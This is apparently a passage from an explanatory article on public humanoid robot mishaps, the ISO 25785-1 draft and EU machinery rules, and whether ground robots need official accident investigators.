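In March 2026, a dancing humanoid at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, hit a table and sent chopsticks and sauces flying. Staff struggled to restrain it, and it carried on for another minute, according to FOX Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. Haidilao said that a guest had asked for the robot to come closer than usual and that the lack of space had affected its movements.

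This explains the collision but not why it took so long to stop the robot. In Jacobs, *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, an employee holds the robot while apparently searching a phone app for its controls. A physical stop button would have been quicker, but if it had cut the power, the robot might have fallen onto the diners or the staff holding it.

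Other makers and operators have also denied a malfunction or said nothing. In Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers say the robot was working "as intended". If they are right, better fault-detection software would not have helped, and the child should have been further away.

In another demonstration, in China, a humanoid kicked towards its engineer twice and knocked the remote control out of the engineer's hands, and the engineer had to retrieve it to regain control. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports no injuries and no announced cause. If the controller had a button that the engineer had to hold down to keep the robot moving, the robot would have stopped as soon as the engineer lost the controller.

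*This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that hit a wall while training for a competition in China, fell on its back and threw out sparks. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026, and that the company had not commented three days later. A stop command cannot prevent a fall in the middle of a flip, so spectators need to stay out of reach of the robot and any parts that break off.

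These videos spread because they are startling, so they give no idea of how often humanoids fail.

### What the safety standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for robots that could become unstable without power. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots, and had reached committee review by June 2026. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a European version as in preparation.

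The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would therefore not cover a humanoid dancing in a restaurant or one kicking a child at a public show.

Other standards cover parts of the field, including driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) and service robots (ISO 13482). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the revised standard for industrial robots, excludes service robots and consumer products. Franklin says the new standard is meant to avoid overlap with the existing ones. It also needs to avoid leaving gaps, because the same humanoid could work in a warehouse one day and a shop the next.

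The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and sets general safety requirements even for machines without their own standard. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A learned program that decides whether a humanoid should stop or fall could need such an assessment if regulators count it as self-evolving.

### Should robots have accident investigators?

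Official investigators read drone flight logs, publish the causes of accidents and recommend changes. Without the AAIB's work, few people outside the manufacturer and the police would know that a loose battery had slowed the drone at Poole. Ground robots mostly lack such investigators, and after an accident in public the main account often comes from the company that made or operated the robot.

Starship and Tallinn's transport company disagreed over whether a robot had left the scene of the bus collision. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a private registry called The Machine Record, gives both accounts and reports that Starship cited its own telemetry and rerouted its robots while it investigated. Unlike a registry, which can collect such claims, an official investigator could check them against the robot's data.

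The case for investigators gets stronger as robots become more common. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. A fault in one model could affect thousands of machines, and owners elsewhere need to hear about it. The proposed Chinese standard would give each humanoid a unique, tamper-proof identifier, making it easier to link reports about the same machine.

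There are also good reasons not to copy the aviation system. Workplace regulators and the police already handle serious injuries, and most robot falls harm only the robot. If 100,000 humanoids each ran for 500 hours a year and fell once every 1,000 hours, there would be 50,000 falls a year, far too many to investigate. Investigations also don't always prevent repeat accidents. The AAIB explained in 2022 how a Matrice 300's arm could fold in flight, but another police drone crashed that way in 2026.

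A narrower system would address most of these objections. Companies would have to report any injury to a member of the public, any robot that did not respond to a stop command, and any robot stranded on a road or railway. They would also have to keep the robot's data. Investigators could then examine the few cases that suggest a fault shared by many machines.
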